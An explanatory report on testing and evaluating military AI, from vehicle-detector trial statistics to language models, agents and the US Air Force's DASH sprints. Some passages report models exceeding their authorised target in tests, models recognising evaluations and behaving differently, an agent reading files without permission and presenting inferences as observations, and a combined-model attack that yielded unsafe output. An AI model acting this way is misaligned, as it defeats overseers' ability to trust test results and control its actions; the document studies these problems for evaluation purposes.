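Officials can enforce most of these requirements only if somebody has tested the system. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Test and Evaluation (T&E)* (2026) describes test and evaluation as "the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence" about how systems behave and perform. Suppose, for example, that a drone flies over a training area and its software labels 200 parked vehicles. Testing produces the labels and a record of the altitude, light and weather. Evaluation compares the labels with the true identity of each vehicle and with the performance promised in the contract.

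Someone then has to decide whether to field the drone. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) treats making that decision, "the determination", as a separate role. Test data alone cannot settle the decision, because a commander with no other means of reconnaissance may reasonably accept a detector that a better-equipped commander would refuse on the same results.

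### From the test range to the field

The American approach to military testing grew out of aviation. *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), a National Academies study for the US Air Force, traces it to 1951, when the service set up a central test organisation to cope with a rush of new aircraft types and too many accidents. Air Force testers traditionally worked in two separate stages. In developmental testing, engineers check that a system meets its technical specifications and contract terms, and for aircraft they focus on whether it is safe to fly. In operational testing, representative service personnel use the system in conditions as close as possible to combat, and evaluators judge whether they can accomplish the mission. An aircraft that failed either stage went back to the engineers. Testing ended once the aircraft had shown that it could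 perform all its intended missions.

Developers seldom finish an AI system, because they retrain its models as conditions change. The National Academies found no clear line between developmental and operational testing for AI, and considered it certain that models in the field would encounter conditions missing from their training data. An official from the Pentagon's operational test office told the committee behind their study that the office's established test designs were insufficient for AI and that it had no equally proven replacements. He also asked, as the committee had, how much testing is enough.

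Newer rules extend testing into a third stage, monitoring after fielding. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of AI but for now excludes generative models, requires a monitoring plan and criteria for when a fielded system needs new tests. Testers must be able to detect drift, where inputs in the field no longer resemble those the model learned from. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the directive part of JSP 936, requires testers to check old skills as well as new ones after an update, since retraining can make a model lose abilities. According to GAO, the Department of Defense planned as of March 2026 to revise its policies on testing weapons by the end of the year.

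Both countries also control who sees the test material. Under the American manual, developers train a model on one dataset, tune it on another and share a third with the testers, who also keep an independent dataset that the developers never see. The British ministry uses a separate verification team with its own data. This separation matters because a developer who can repeatedly test a model on the same images will end up choosing the version that happens to suit them, even unintentionally. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, grades the independence of evidence on four levels, from self-assessment by the team that builds or runs the system to assessment by an outside party with no commercial stake in the result.

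### An assurance case for a vehicle detector

Tate wanted an authority to see an assurance case, meaning an explicit argument, before it approves a system. A file of test results is not such an argument. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) describes an assurance case as a hierarchy in which evidence supports smaller claims, and those claims support a main claim.

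A drone might use software to mark military trucks in its video for an operator. The programme office might claim that the software marks fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as military when the drone flies 500 to 1,500 metres above farmland in summer daylight. Its evidence is a trial in which the drone filmed 300 different civilian vehicles and the software marked none of them as military.

The office still needs to argue that the trial resembles the drone's future use. It might point out that the test drone carried the same camera as the ones the unit will fly, that testers spread the flights across the altitude range and the hours of daylight, and that the cars, tractors and lorries matched those in the region where the unit will operate. A reviewer can challenge each statement separately. If the testers flew only at noon, for example, the office has to limit its claim to noon or test at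 other hours.

In *The Practical Role of ‘Test and Evaluation’ in Military AI*, Callahan (2025), who works for the AI vendor Scale AI, gives a harder example of a convoy of identical commercial pickup trucks, a type that both civilians and irregular fighters drive. If the trial included no pickups, its 300 clean results are no evidence of how the system would perform on that convoy. The paper on agentic systems mainly addresses gaps of this kind, where claims and evidence without a sound argument "create the appearance of assurance".

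The claim must also concern the right errors. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a hypothetical chemical-weapons alarm whose maker has an incentive to catch every attack. The maker would then penalise missed attacks so heavily in training that false alarms could make the device unusable. The drone's programme office has the opposite problem, because a detector that never marks anything would pass its trial perfectly. The office needs a second claim about how many military trucks the detector misses, and separate trials to test it.

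### What a clean record supports

Suppose the detector wrongly marks a civilian vehicle with probability p. It gets one vehicle right with probability 1 − p, and n vehicles in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Evaluators want to know how large p could be before a clean run became implausible, and they usually draw that line at 5%. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper bound:

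p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For more than about 30 trials, this bound is close to 3/n. With 300 vehicles it is 0.99%, so the trial narrowly supports the claim of "under 1%". The 95% confidence means that if the true rate were 1% or more, a clean run of 300 would happen less than one time in twenty.

| Claim about the failure rate | Clean trials needed at 95% confidence | Time at 100 trials a day |
|---|---|---|
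| Under 1 in 10 | 29 | Less than a day |
| Under 1 in 100 | 299 | 3 days |
| Under 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 30 days |
| Under 1 in 10,000 | About 30,000 | 10 months |
| Under 1 in 1,000,000 | About 3 million | 82 years |

Because the cost of testing rises so steeply, *R-BED* requires evaluators to fix the tolerable failure rate before the test. Otherwise a programme could run as many trials as it can afford and then declare the resulting bound acceptable. If the bound exceeds the tolerable rate, the framework classes the claim as unresolved, which is neither a pass nor proof of a fault.

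Evaluators can allow for one error and still support a claim that the error rate is under 1%, but they need 473 trials instead of 299 and have to choose that plan in advance. If engineers correct the fault that caused the error, they have built a new detector, and the count starts again.

Most detectors make some errors, and evaluators report their accuracy with a margin of error. If a detector labels 95% of 200 vehicles correctly, the margin is 1.96 × √(0.95 × 0.05 / 200), or about 3 percentage points, so its true accuracy probably lies between 92% and 98%. Halving the margin takes four times as many vehicles. A rival that scores 93% on another 200 vehicles might be just as good, so an official who chooses between them on those scores is choosing mostly by chance.

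### Conditions behind the numbers

These calculations assume a fixed system, so the 300 clean results no longer apply to the detector once its developer retrains it. For systems critical to safety or a mission, the National Academies recommended an operational test of every substantive update before fielding, even if it had to be a small test in simulation. They expected later updates to need less testing than early ones. That may be sensible, but engineers have to justify a shorter test with evidence that the update left most of the detector's behaviour unchanged.

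The trials must also be independent of one another. A ten-second clip of one lorry at 30 frames per second contains 300 frames, but it is closer to one trial than to 300, because a detector that gets the first frame right will probably get the next one right. Footage of different vehicles filmed on the same cloudless morning has the same problem to a lesser degree.

A test can be scored only if someone knows the right answer. Testers can identify a truck they parked themselves, but an image of Callahan's pickups may contain nothing that distinguishes a fighter from a farmer. Generative models often write text for which no single correct answer exists.

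Finally, the test cases must come from the conditions of use, in the same proportions. Suppose the detector is right 95% of the time about both military and civilian vehicles, and testers show it equal numbers of each. Nearly all its alerts will be correct. Now suppose the same detector, with the same accuracy, flies over a district where 20 of every 1,000 vehicles are military. It will mark 19 of those 20, but also 49 of the 980 civilian ones, so 49 of its 68 alerts will be false.

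Test ranges often cannot reproduce the conditions in which a military system will be used. The UK Ministry of Defence considers it neither practical nor affordable to test increasingly capable and connected systems realistically within Britain. Satellites observe the ranges, and testers cannot usefully reproduce an enemy's most advanced equipment or easily recreate a battlefield with heavy radio jamming. The ministry therefore wants to combine live trials with simulation. The programme office would then also have to show, as part of the assurance case, that the simulation resembles the battlefield.

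An enemy will also look for the conditions in which the detector performs worst, whereas random sampling measures its average performance. The Department of Defense guidebook therefore calls for separate tests of average and worst-case behaviour. For the worst case, it suggests adversarial searches, in which testers use the result of each trial to choose the next. They might add a little more camouflage netting each time until the detector fails. Such a search can reveal weaknesses, but testers can't calculate a failure rate from it because they chose the trials to make the detector fail.

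### Why engineers also study the design

The case against relying on tests alone is clearest for systems that must be very safe. Aviation authorities want catastrophic failures to occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that if all we know about a system is that it has run for n hours without failing, it has only about a 50–50 chance of running another n hours without failing. Showing a rate of one in a billion would therefore take about a billion hours of testing, or 115,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take more than a century.

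Airliners are nevertheless safe, because engineers examine how the software works as well as how it performs. They work out what could go wrong and write requirements to guard against it. They then show that the specification meets those requirements, that the program meets the specification, and that any extra code does no harm. So before the main testing begins, they have grounds to believe that the program contains few or no faults.

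That prior knowledge makes each hour of testing stronger evidence. In one method that Bloomfield and Rushby describe, engineers who are already 95% confident that a system has no faults can expect another 10n hours without a failure once it has run for n hours without one. If a new aircraft type will fly 100,000 hours in its first year, 10,000 failure-free hours of testing are enough to put it into service, and each year of safe flying provides evidence for the next. Koopman, another safety researcher, has criticised this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that it also needs the knowledge of the design, and that early users face a higher risk than later ones.

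Knowing how a system is designed also lets testers draw conclusions about conditions they did not test. If an aircraft flies well at 8,000 and 9,000 metres, engineers can be fairly sure it will at 8,500, because aerodynamic behaviour mostly changes smoothly and they can use physics to predict the exceptions, such as the abrupt changes near the speed of sound. The guidebook points out that for most machine learning, no theory predicts where such changes will occur. A slightly different shadow may cause a model to mistake a tractor for a truck, and such errors can occur anywhere in the range of conditions, not just at its edges. Standard test plans assume smooth behaviour between test points, so they tend to make a learned model look more predictable than it is.

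Bloomfield and Rushby think this rules out the aviation method for AI components at present. Engineers cannot explain what a trained model has learned well enough to argue that it is free of faults. They consider proposals for "Guaranteed Safe AI" speculative. The guidebook presents mathematical proof somewhat more favorably, as a method that in some cases can put a limit on a trained model's worst errors. But a limit on how much an output can change when the pixels change slightly would not show that the training photographs included the right trucks.

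### A person or a second system behind the first

But few military systems have to be as safe as an airliner. A detector that wrongly marks a tractor harms nobody if an analyst checks the picture and dismisses the alert. When an uncrewed aircraft crashes, nobody on board is killed, and CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, recommended that test safety policies reflect this difference in risk. Bloomfield and Rushby's scale allows for such uses. They call one failure in 1,000 weak assurance, one in a million modest and one in a billion strong. They accept that testing might measure a rate of one in 1,000 directly, though they warn that doing it properly is very demanding.

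A backup can also reduce the amount of testing needed. If evaluators show that the detector is wrong less than once in 100 vehicles, and that its operator overlooks fewer than one in ten of its errors, then fewer than one vehicle in 1,000 produces an error that the operator misses. Demonstrating that rate directly would take 2,995 error-free trials, but demonstrating the two claims separately takes only 299 and 29. Confidence falls slightly, from 95% to about 90%, because either claim could be mistaken.

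The 29 errors are hard to find. A detector that made no mistakes in 299 trials leaves none for the operator to catch, so testers have to plant some, and planted errors may be easier to spot than real ones. Dust that makes the software mistake a tractor for a military truck may well fool a person too. If operators catch only half of the real errors, the combined error rate could be as high as one in 200, five times the calculated rate.

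Engineers can also back up the detector with another machine. The guidebook describes runtime assurance, in which a monitor continually selects either the learned model or a less capable but more dependable alternative. Testers must then also show that the monitor detects when the model is unreliable, that the switch happens in time and that the alternative can do the job. If the alternative is a person, they also have to check for fatigue and slow reactions.

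Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards of this kind because a simple guard can meet a high standard even if the AI behind it cannot. A short conventional program can keep a drone inside its assigned area by comparing its position with a map. An AI's judgment that a truck is military is harder to guard, because the guard must also recognise the truck, probably with machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest using differently built models and restricting each to narrow conditions, which reduces the trust placed in any one model. But two detectors trained on similar photographs may make the same mistakes.

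The argument for tolerating weaker assurance is therefore good for an analyst who has an hour and other sources to consult, but much weaker for a crew that has ten seconds. It weakens further as the system handles more cases. If a fleet of drones films 10,000 civilian vehicles a day and one in 1,000 produces an uncaught error, commanders will receive ten false reports daily. When AI supports important or risky decisions, the UK Ministry of Defence recommends that a relevant expert check its output. An official who relies on that check to justify a weaker detector should include the expert in the trials, with a normal workload and no more time than the real task allows.

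## Why do generative models strain established testing?

Tests suited to a vehicle detector assume that the system stays the same and has a short list of possible answers. Armed forces now also rely on language models, which change and have no short list of possible answers. Testing rules have lagged behind adoption. For example, the US Defense Department's 2024 manual on operational tests of AI left out generative models.

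### What armed forces have fielded

American forces began with small trials. Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the Defense Department was testing five language models in an exercise, and in August Kathleen Hicks set up Task Force Lima to assess and coordinate the department's use of generative AI. In June 2024 the Air Force Research Laboratory released NIPRGPT, an experimental chatbot for unclassified work. It had 80,000 users within months (Albon, 2024, *Air Force's ChatGPT-like AI pilot draws 80K users in initial months*), and they used it for tasks ranging from drafting text to writing code.

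GenAI.mil made such tools available to almost everyone in the department, more than three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. It launched in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. A little over a week later, DefenseScoop's *The era of GenAI.mil is here* (2025) described mixed reactions and many questions. Use still grew, and the Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported more than one million unique users after two months. ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on 31 August 2026, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026), while a contract dispute kept Anthropic's Claude off the platform.

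All three models cleared Impact Level 5, the department's highest authorisation for environments that hold sensitive unclassified data. *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026) reported that ChatGPT's approval came after months of security testing. Such clearance protects what users type in but does not establish that the models' replies are correct.

Official counts of GenAI.mil users differ. James Mazol, the deputy under secretary for research and engineering, said on 22 September that 1.7 million people had used the platform and that about half a million seemed to use generative AI nearly every day. Harper (2026), in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, also quoted his plan to bring the newest models to secret and top-secret networks. That same week, Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*, reported the figure of more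 than 2 million from the Pentagon's top AI officer. The two officials may have counted different things. Both totals are more than 20 times the 80,000 users that Mazol gave for the start of President Trump's second term.

Users also build their own agents on the platform. The Department of War counted hundreds of thousands of them within the first six months.

The Department of War's Agent Network brings AI agents closer to combat. According to *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, the department's press release of 25 June 2026, the agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". They do not select or strike targets on their own. The department's AI office runs the programme with the Pacific, Southern and European commands. The programme builds on Palantir's command software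 and on agent-coordination technology from Lumbra, a smaller firm. The department promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" but did not describe the tests. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) noted continuing concerns about the power and governance of software agents.

Other armed forces are also pursuing generative AI. NATO bought a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System in March 2025 and announced that the system would use large language models alongside other kinds of AI. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers linked to China's People's Liberation Army had adapted Llama, Meta's openly released model, into a military question-answering tool called ChatBIT. This research does not show that Chinese units use the tool.

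### Answers without an answer key

Testers of traditional software, such as the vehicle detector, know the correct output for each input in advance. In *Test and Evaluation of Large Language Models to Support Informed Government Acquisition*, Chandrasekaran, Mayer and Frase (2025) doubt that this is enough to test a language model, which performs many different tasks and takes instructions in ordinary language.

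Suppose a staff officer asks a model for a plan to get a brigade across a river. Two good planners would write different plans, and a bad plan may read as well as a good one. Testers therefore lack what software engineers call an oracle, a standard for judging an output. A computer could mark the model's answers to multiple-choice questions about river crossings, but the score would only measure how well the model answers such questions.

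Another weakness of benchmarks, or ready-made question sets, is that a model may reproduce answers it could not have worked out if the questions and answers were in its training text. O'Brien (2025), in *Advancing the Test Science of LLM-enabled Systems*, therefore advises military evaluators to write their own questions. O'Brien, a former chief evaluator at the Army Evaluation Center, compares benchmarks to the engineers' stage of military testing and considers them optional for the operational stage.

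A generative model's inputs are as open-ended as its outputs. Chandrasekaran and colleagues describe a hypothetical agency that buys small drones to search disaster sites. Software transcribes an operator's speech, and a language model inside the drone turns the text into flight commands. The agency does not know which model it is or what data its developer used, cannot change the model, and has one acceptance test before it commits to a large purchase. Testers can easily try "search the north bank", but they cannot cover every command like "not that roof, the one behind it, no, left", which an operator might give during a flood.

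### A thousand prompts that count as 182

Changes in wording that wouldn't matter to a person can change a model's reply. O'Brien suggests that testers write pairs of prompts that differ only in a typo or in the direction of the question. A model trained on the sentence "the 4th Regiment guards the eastern bridge" may correctly answer what the regiment guards but fail to answer who guards the bridge. Researchers described this "reversal curse" in models from 2023. Newer models may handle it better, but evaluators need to test them to find out.

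Rewording also affects the statistics, because a model's results on different phrasings of the same scenario are not independent. Suppose an evaluator writes 100 scenarios, each about the fuel a particular unit needs on a particular road, and phrases each in ten ways to get 1,000 prompts. A model that has the wrong consumption figure for one type of tank will tend to fail all ten versions of a scenario involving that tank.

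Statisticians describe this tendency with a within-scenario correlation, which is 0 when the result for one wording doesn't help predict the result for the next and 1 when all ten wordings succeed or fail together. At a correlation of 0.5, a model that is wrong 10% of the time overall has a 55% chance of failing a second wording once it has failed the first.

Correlated results make an average less certain. With m wordings for each scenario and a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent prompts. Dividing the number of prompts by that factor gives the number of independent prompts that would carry the same information:

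1,000 / (1 + (10 − 1) × 0.5) = 1,000 / 5.5 ≈ 182

If the model answers 95% of the prompts correctly, the margin of error is therefore about 3.2 percentage points, not the 1.4 that an evaluator would calculate by treating the 1,000 trials as independent. Adding more wordings would barely narrow this margin, because at this correlation the 100 scenarios can never provide more information than 200 independent prompts.

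A test with 1,000 unrelated scenarios, each worded one way, would carry the full information of 1,000 prompts, but it would not show the effect of wording. The better design depends on the claim the evaluator wants to support. The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and in a real test the evaluator has to estimate it from the results.

Prompts can also influence one another directly. If a tester asks 50 questions in one conversation, the model generates each reply from text that includes the earlier questions and replies. O'Brien tells testers to check for this before treating the answers as separate trials.

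### Different answers to the same question

A language model calculates how likely each possible next piece of text is, and usually picks one with some randomness. A setting called temperature controls the amount of randomness, but turning it down doesn't fully remove variation between runs. Experiments cited in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, a review that Ulysse Richard, Heather Frase and four colleagues published in August 2026, found substantial differences even under settings that users expect to remove them.

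One correct reply may be luck. Suppose a model gets a certain fuel figure right in 80% of runs. Testers who ask for the figure once will pass the model four times out of five, while testers who ask ten times will catch at least one error about nine times out of ten.

Two models with the same average score can fail in very different ways. One might always answer the same 80 of 100 questions correctly and fail the other 20. Another might answer each question correctly in 80% of runs. Both score 80%, but staff can learn to avoid the subjects on which the first model fails, while the second can fail on any subject.

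There are many good ways to summarise an intelligence report, so a model's summaries can differ without being faulty. O'Brien accepts such differences as long as the model does not alternate between acceptable and unacceptable summaries. A tester who required identical text would reject useful systems. O'Brien's standard avoids this, but somebody has to judge every version.

### The user's influence on the answer

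A language model's reply depends on what its user seems to believe, whereas a gunner's opinion has no effect on how a detector labels a truck. Developers train language models partly on people's ratings of replies, which can reward agreement with the user over accuracy. Researchers call the resulting tendency sycophancy.

A test can miss a sycophantic model's errors when the evaluator knows more than the intended user. For example, an officer might ask, "Since the eastern bridge can carry our tanks, how long will the crossing take?" The tanks weigh 60 tonnes, but the engineers' report in the model's document collection gives the bridge a limit of 40. A sycophantic model accepts the false premise and calculates a crossing time. An evaluator who knows the report would probably ask the question without that premise, receive a correct answer and record a success.

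O'Brien proposes a separate set of prompts to test for this fault. In some, the right answer is "no", or the model has to contradict something false the user has said. Others contain an easily overlooked exception, or ask for something that is not in the documents, so the correct reply is "I don't know". A tester can also respond to a correct answer with "Are you sure?" and see whether the model abandons it.

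Sycophancy also undermines a calculation that worked for the vehicle detector, where an operator who caught nine in ten errors reduced the combined error rate tenfold. An operator who wrongly believes that the bridge will hold is unlikely to catch the error when the model's output matches that belief.

### Errors along a chain of steps

An agent can turn a small error rate into a large one. Suppose an agent prepares a supply plan in 20 steps, which include reading unit reports, choosing a road and calculating fuel. Each step has a 99% chance of being right if all the earlier ones were. The chance that all 20 are right is:

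0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

If a model gets 99% on a test of single steps and its errors are independent, nearly one in five of its 20-step plans will contain an error. With 100 steps, only about 37% of plans would be free of errors. For 99% of 20-step plans to be free of errors, the model could fail on no more than about one step in 2,000. Demonstrating that with 95% confidence would take about 6,000 test steps without an error.

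The share of usable plans could be higher than 82%, because some of these errors may do no harm. For example, an agent may detect an absurd fuel total and go back to correct it. An early error can do more damage than a late one, because each output becomes the next input. If the agent picks the wrong road in its third step, the remaining 17 steps may contain no new errors and still produce a plan for the wrong road.

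For this reason, the steps of one run are not independent trials. An evaluator who watches 1,000 runs of 20 steps has at most 1,000 independent trials, and counting 20,000 would overstate the certainty of the result. Grading only the finished plan can also miss violations along the way. For example, an agent might open a file it had no permission to read and still reach the right fuel total.

### New versions, and models that recognise a test

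Even a well-designed test result applies only to the version tested. OpenAI tested whether its models go beyond their authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in none. OpenAI ran the older model without the safeguards that it adds in its products, so customers would not necessarily have seen this rate. The change was an improvement, but an authority that relied on the old result would have been badly wrong about the new model, and the next change could make behaviour worse. O'Brien recommends keeping the system fixed during a test and repeating the test after each update, but the Pentagon's goal of fielding new models within 30 days makes this hard to do.

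Some models also show signs of recognising that they are being tested. OpenAI's report on its own testing of one model, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), has a section on "verbalized metagaming", which is when a model reasons in writing about how its answer will be graded or rewarded. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should weigh this absence against the findings on evaluation awareness and the limits of monitoring.

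Written reasoning of this kind is one of the main places evaluators look for signs that a model has recognised a test. But a model could recognise a test without writing about it, and evaluators who relied on the reasoning would miss that recognition.

A model that recognises a test may still answer as it would have anyway. But the calculations that estimate a failure rate from a clean test record assume that the rate is the same in the field, and evaluators can no longer take this for granted. Suppose a model recognises 80% of test prompts as tests, and makes errors on 0.1% of those and on 5% of all other prompts. The measured error rate will be about 1.1%, while users will experience 5%. Testing more prompts of the same kind would reduce the estimate's margin of error without bringing it closer to 5%.

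Military tests may be easy for a model to recognise because exercises often use invented countries and tidy reports. OpenAI's findings concern its general models. The version on GenAI.mil may behave differently, and finding out would also require a test.

### The review of August 2026

Richard, Frase and colleagues asked how far established testing methods can support confidence in AI agents that help commanders direct their forces. They collected 26 documents on testing, mostly from American, British and NATO bodies, and extracted 240 practices. They counted a practice if the document made clear what the testers examine, when, and against what criterion. They then examined the assumptions behind each method about the system under test and identified eight, in four groups. They concluded that the typical properties of agents weaken all eight.

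| Group | What established tests assume | How an agent weakens the assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can sort relevant behaviour into classes and sample each class | The agent combines its tools into actions that nobody listed |
| Specifiability | Testers can specify the inputs when they design the test | The agent decides during a run which sources to consult |
| Specifiability | The set of connected tools and platforms stays fixed | New tools and subordinate agents can join after certification |
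| Stability | Repeated trials are independent draws from a stable process | An early difference changes all later steps |
| Stability | Evidence stays valid until somebody declares a change | The agent's memory grows while the software version stays the same |
| Stability | The objective stays fixed | The agent reorders its priorities as the situation develops |
| Composability | Tests of the parts predict the behaviour of the whole | Agents exchange free text that no specification covers |
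| Supervisability | An operator can understand the system and intervene in time | Speed, opacity and delegation leave the operator less to go on and less time |

One of the review's five command scenarios shows how evidence can stop being valid without anybody noticing. An agent maintains a naval task group's shared map of ships, aircraft and submarines, combining radar, airborne surveillance, underwater sensors and reports from allies. When it finds a gap, it decides which ship or aircraft to query. The map's completeness therefore depends partly on the agent's judgement of what is missing, and a tester who changes the conditions also changes which information the agent collects.

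Suppose the agent loses radar contact with a small vessel during the night and infers from its last course that it was a fishing boat on its way home. The agent passes on this inference together with real observations without marking the difference, so the officer who takes over the map in the morning sees a fishing boat on it. After a week, the map may rest on many such inferences, which the agent uses to decide where to look next.

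The agent had accumulated none of this memory when testers examined it. The navy could erase the memory at each change of watch, but an agent that forgets the situation every few hours is useless for this job. Because the software version has not changed, no rule requires a new test, and the agent is still listed as approved even though its test results no longer describe it.

Richard and colleagues think the public record cannot support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable", but they do not conclude that testing agents is impossible. They propose ten narrower claims that better methods might support.

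Three of these concern the specification. First, an authority could approve an agent for one limited role and setting. This idea comes from self-driving cars, whose makers state the roads, weather and speeds they built each car for, but a battlefield is harder to describe in advance, partly because an enemy is trying to change it. Second, reviewers could learn to recognise an unsafe plan from its steps, even when the final answer looks acceptable. Third, software could check high-consequence actions against precise rules before the agent carries them out. It could enforce a rule such as "no unit moves without an authorisation code", but "protect the main attack" is too vague.

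Another three claims deal with change over time. Testers would have to separate a real shift in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs, which they can measure by repeating one task with the same version, tools and starting memory. They would then have to trace the shift to its cause and judge whether the agent had responded sensibly to new intelligence or drifted from the commander's intent. Finally, an authorised correction would have to reach every decision that depends on the wrong information in time to make a difference. In the naval example, deleting the fishing boat from the map is not enough if the agent has already moved a patrol aircraft because of it.

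The last four claims apply to teams of agents. Evaluators would have to re-establish confidence in the team as a whole instead of adding up its members' results. They would also have to be able to test the messages between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect behaviour that appears only in the group. The review cites a 2024 experiment in which two models each complied with fewer than 3% of an attacker's harmful requests, but an attacker who combined them obtained unsafe output 43% of the time. This refutes the general assumption that a system made of safe parts is safe. The 43% is not evidence about Agent Network, however, because the experiment tested a deliberate attack rather than a command system.

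A defence ministry can draw only limited conclusions from the review. It does not assess supervisability, the eighth assumption, because evidence about operators requires experiments with people and a stable record of the agent's performance for comparison. It infers the other weaknesses from descriptions of agents and test methods, without testing an agent, and classified programmes may already have solved some of them. The review also excludes chatbots that answer one question and retain nothing, so its findings fit Agent Network better than a single request to GenAI.mil.

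### What better tests can restore

O'Brien proposes planning for variable behaviour with designed experiments, in which testers change several conditions systematically and record the effect of each. Many military AI assistants base their replies on passages they look up in a fixed collection of documents. For such a system, a tester might vary the user's experience, the time available, the type of question, the quality of the documents and the number of typos. Testing three levels of each condition would require 243 combinations, and running each combination ten times would take 2,430 trials.

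Standard designs reduce this number. Eighteen well-chosen combinations can include every pair of levels, such as a novice user with a badly scanned document, but they can miss a failure that occurs only when three conditions coincide. Testers of ordinary software accept that risk because most faults in such software involve only a few conditions. Richard and colleagues point out that nobody has validated this assumption for agents.

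A designed experiment gives evaluators back much of the control they lose when a model accepts open-ended input. They can state the conditions under which a failure rate applies and can often identify which condition caused a failure. But the method works only for defined tasks, so it suits a fuel-planning assistant better than a platform on which people ask about anything.

Experts can score answers when there is no answer key. O'Brien recommends a jury of specialists for summaries, reasoning and ambiguous questions, and would use another language model as the marker only where a question has exactly one right answer. Models also make mistakes when marking. If a model is right 90% of the time about both good and bad answers, it will measure a success rate of 86% for a system whose true rate is 95%. Its verdicts can also change when someone rewords the marking instructions without changing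 their meaning. In one experiment that Richard and colleagues cite, researchers rewrote an agent's stated reasoning but left its actions unchanged, and the rate at which the model judges wrongly approved its work rose by up to 90%.

Specialists are slower, and three of them spending five minutes each on every answer to 1,000 prompts would need 250 hours in total. They will also disagree about some river crossings. These disagreements are useful because they show the evaluator which questions have no settled answer, and a high score on those would mean little. A panel of specialists therefore restores a standard for judging open-ended output, though it is less exact than the standard for identifying a truck, where the right answer is known.

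For systems that change in service, Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which evidence expires and making a named person responsible for the remaining uncertainty. An approval might lapse when the supplier replaces the model, someone connects a new tool, or the agent's behaviour moves outside its normal range. To detect such a change in behaviour, testers could keep a frozen copy of the approved system, regularly run it on a sample of the real inputs, and compare its output with the deployed agent's. In the naval scenario, a growing difference between the two maps would reveal the effect of the agent's memory even though its version number had not changed.

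This replaces the assumption that old evidence is still valid with a rule for when it stops being valid. The rule is hard to set because no one has established how much change should trigger a new test. A threshold that is too tight will repeatedly take a working tool away from commanders, while one that is too loose will leave a system approved after the evidence for it is out of date. Monitoring also partly addresses the problem of models that recognise tests, because a model is less likely to mistake real work for a test. But this evidence becomes available only after people have begun to rely on the system.

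Together these methods could justify confidence in a supply-planning agent with a defined role, a fixed set of tools and a jury that marks its work again after every update. A headquarters could probably find 250 hours to mark one such agent's work, even several times a year. It could not do that for the hundreds of thousands of agents that GenAI.mil users built in the platform's first six months, many of which may have no defined role and no one responsible for testing them.

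## How reliable are generative models in staff and planning work?

Claims that a military AI tool "works" often merge three questions: whether its output is correct, whether it is useful after editing, and whether people notice its errors. For example, a language model might draft a brigade's fuel plan that puts one of five refuelling points on a road that a flood has washed away. The draft is wrong, but it may still be useful if a logistics officer can correct it in ten minutes instead of spending an afternoon writing a new one. It becomes dangerous if nobody notices the mistake before the fuel trucks leave. The operations order that XVIII Airborne Corps produced in weeks instead of months is evidence only of usefulness.

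### The Air Force's planning sprints

The best-known comparison of people and software on such work is a series of US Air Force experiments called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. In three rounds in 2025, programmers from several companies and one Air Force team built tools for battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The Air Force then compared the results with those of people working alone.

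| Round | Task | Speed | Number of options | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, April 2025 | Decide which actions are possible, permitted and desirable | Decisions seven times faster with the tools | Three times as many valid solutions | Machine errors on par with human errors |
| DASH 2, summer 2025 | Choose a weapon for a target | About 8 seconds, against 16 minutes for people | 10 against 3 by one account, 30 times as many by another | Accuracy on par with people |
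| DASH 3, September 2025 | Plan a whole course of action | Under a minute, against about 19 minutes | Several per problem | 97% workable for the best tool, 48% for people |

*Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025) reports that battle managers in the first round worked through a simulated battle without the tools, then a similar one with them. Practice from the earlier battle may explain part of the gain, but it is unlikely to explain a sevenfold one.

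In the second round, two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, according to the U.S. Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. That is roughly 300 per problem, far more than a crew can read. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time. At that rate, 90 of every 300 would be faulty, and the crew would need a way to find them. The department projected that a single adjustment would have raised the figure above 90%.

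Space Force Major General Robert Claude was more cautious. He told The War Zone, in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, that the faster options "weren't necessarily completely viable". As an example, he described a tool that picks an infrared-guided weapon without accounting for cloud, which can blind the weapon's sensor. He also gave the lower of the two counts, 10 options against 3. The counts probably measure different things, such as a tool's total output and the options it offered for one problem.

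*Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) reports the most quoted result, which came from the third round: 97% of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. Two months earlier, people and software had been about equally accurate. Better software may explain some of the change, but several features of the experiment may also have contributed.

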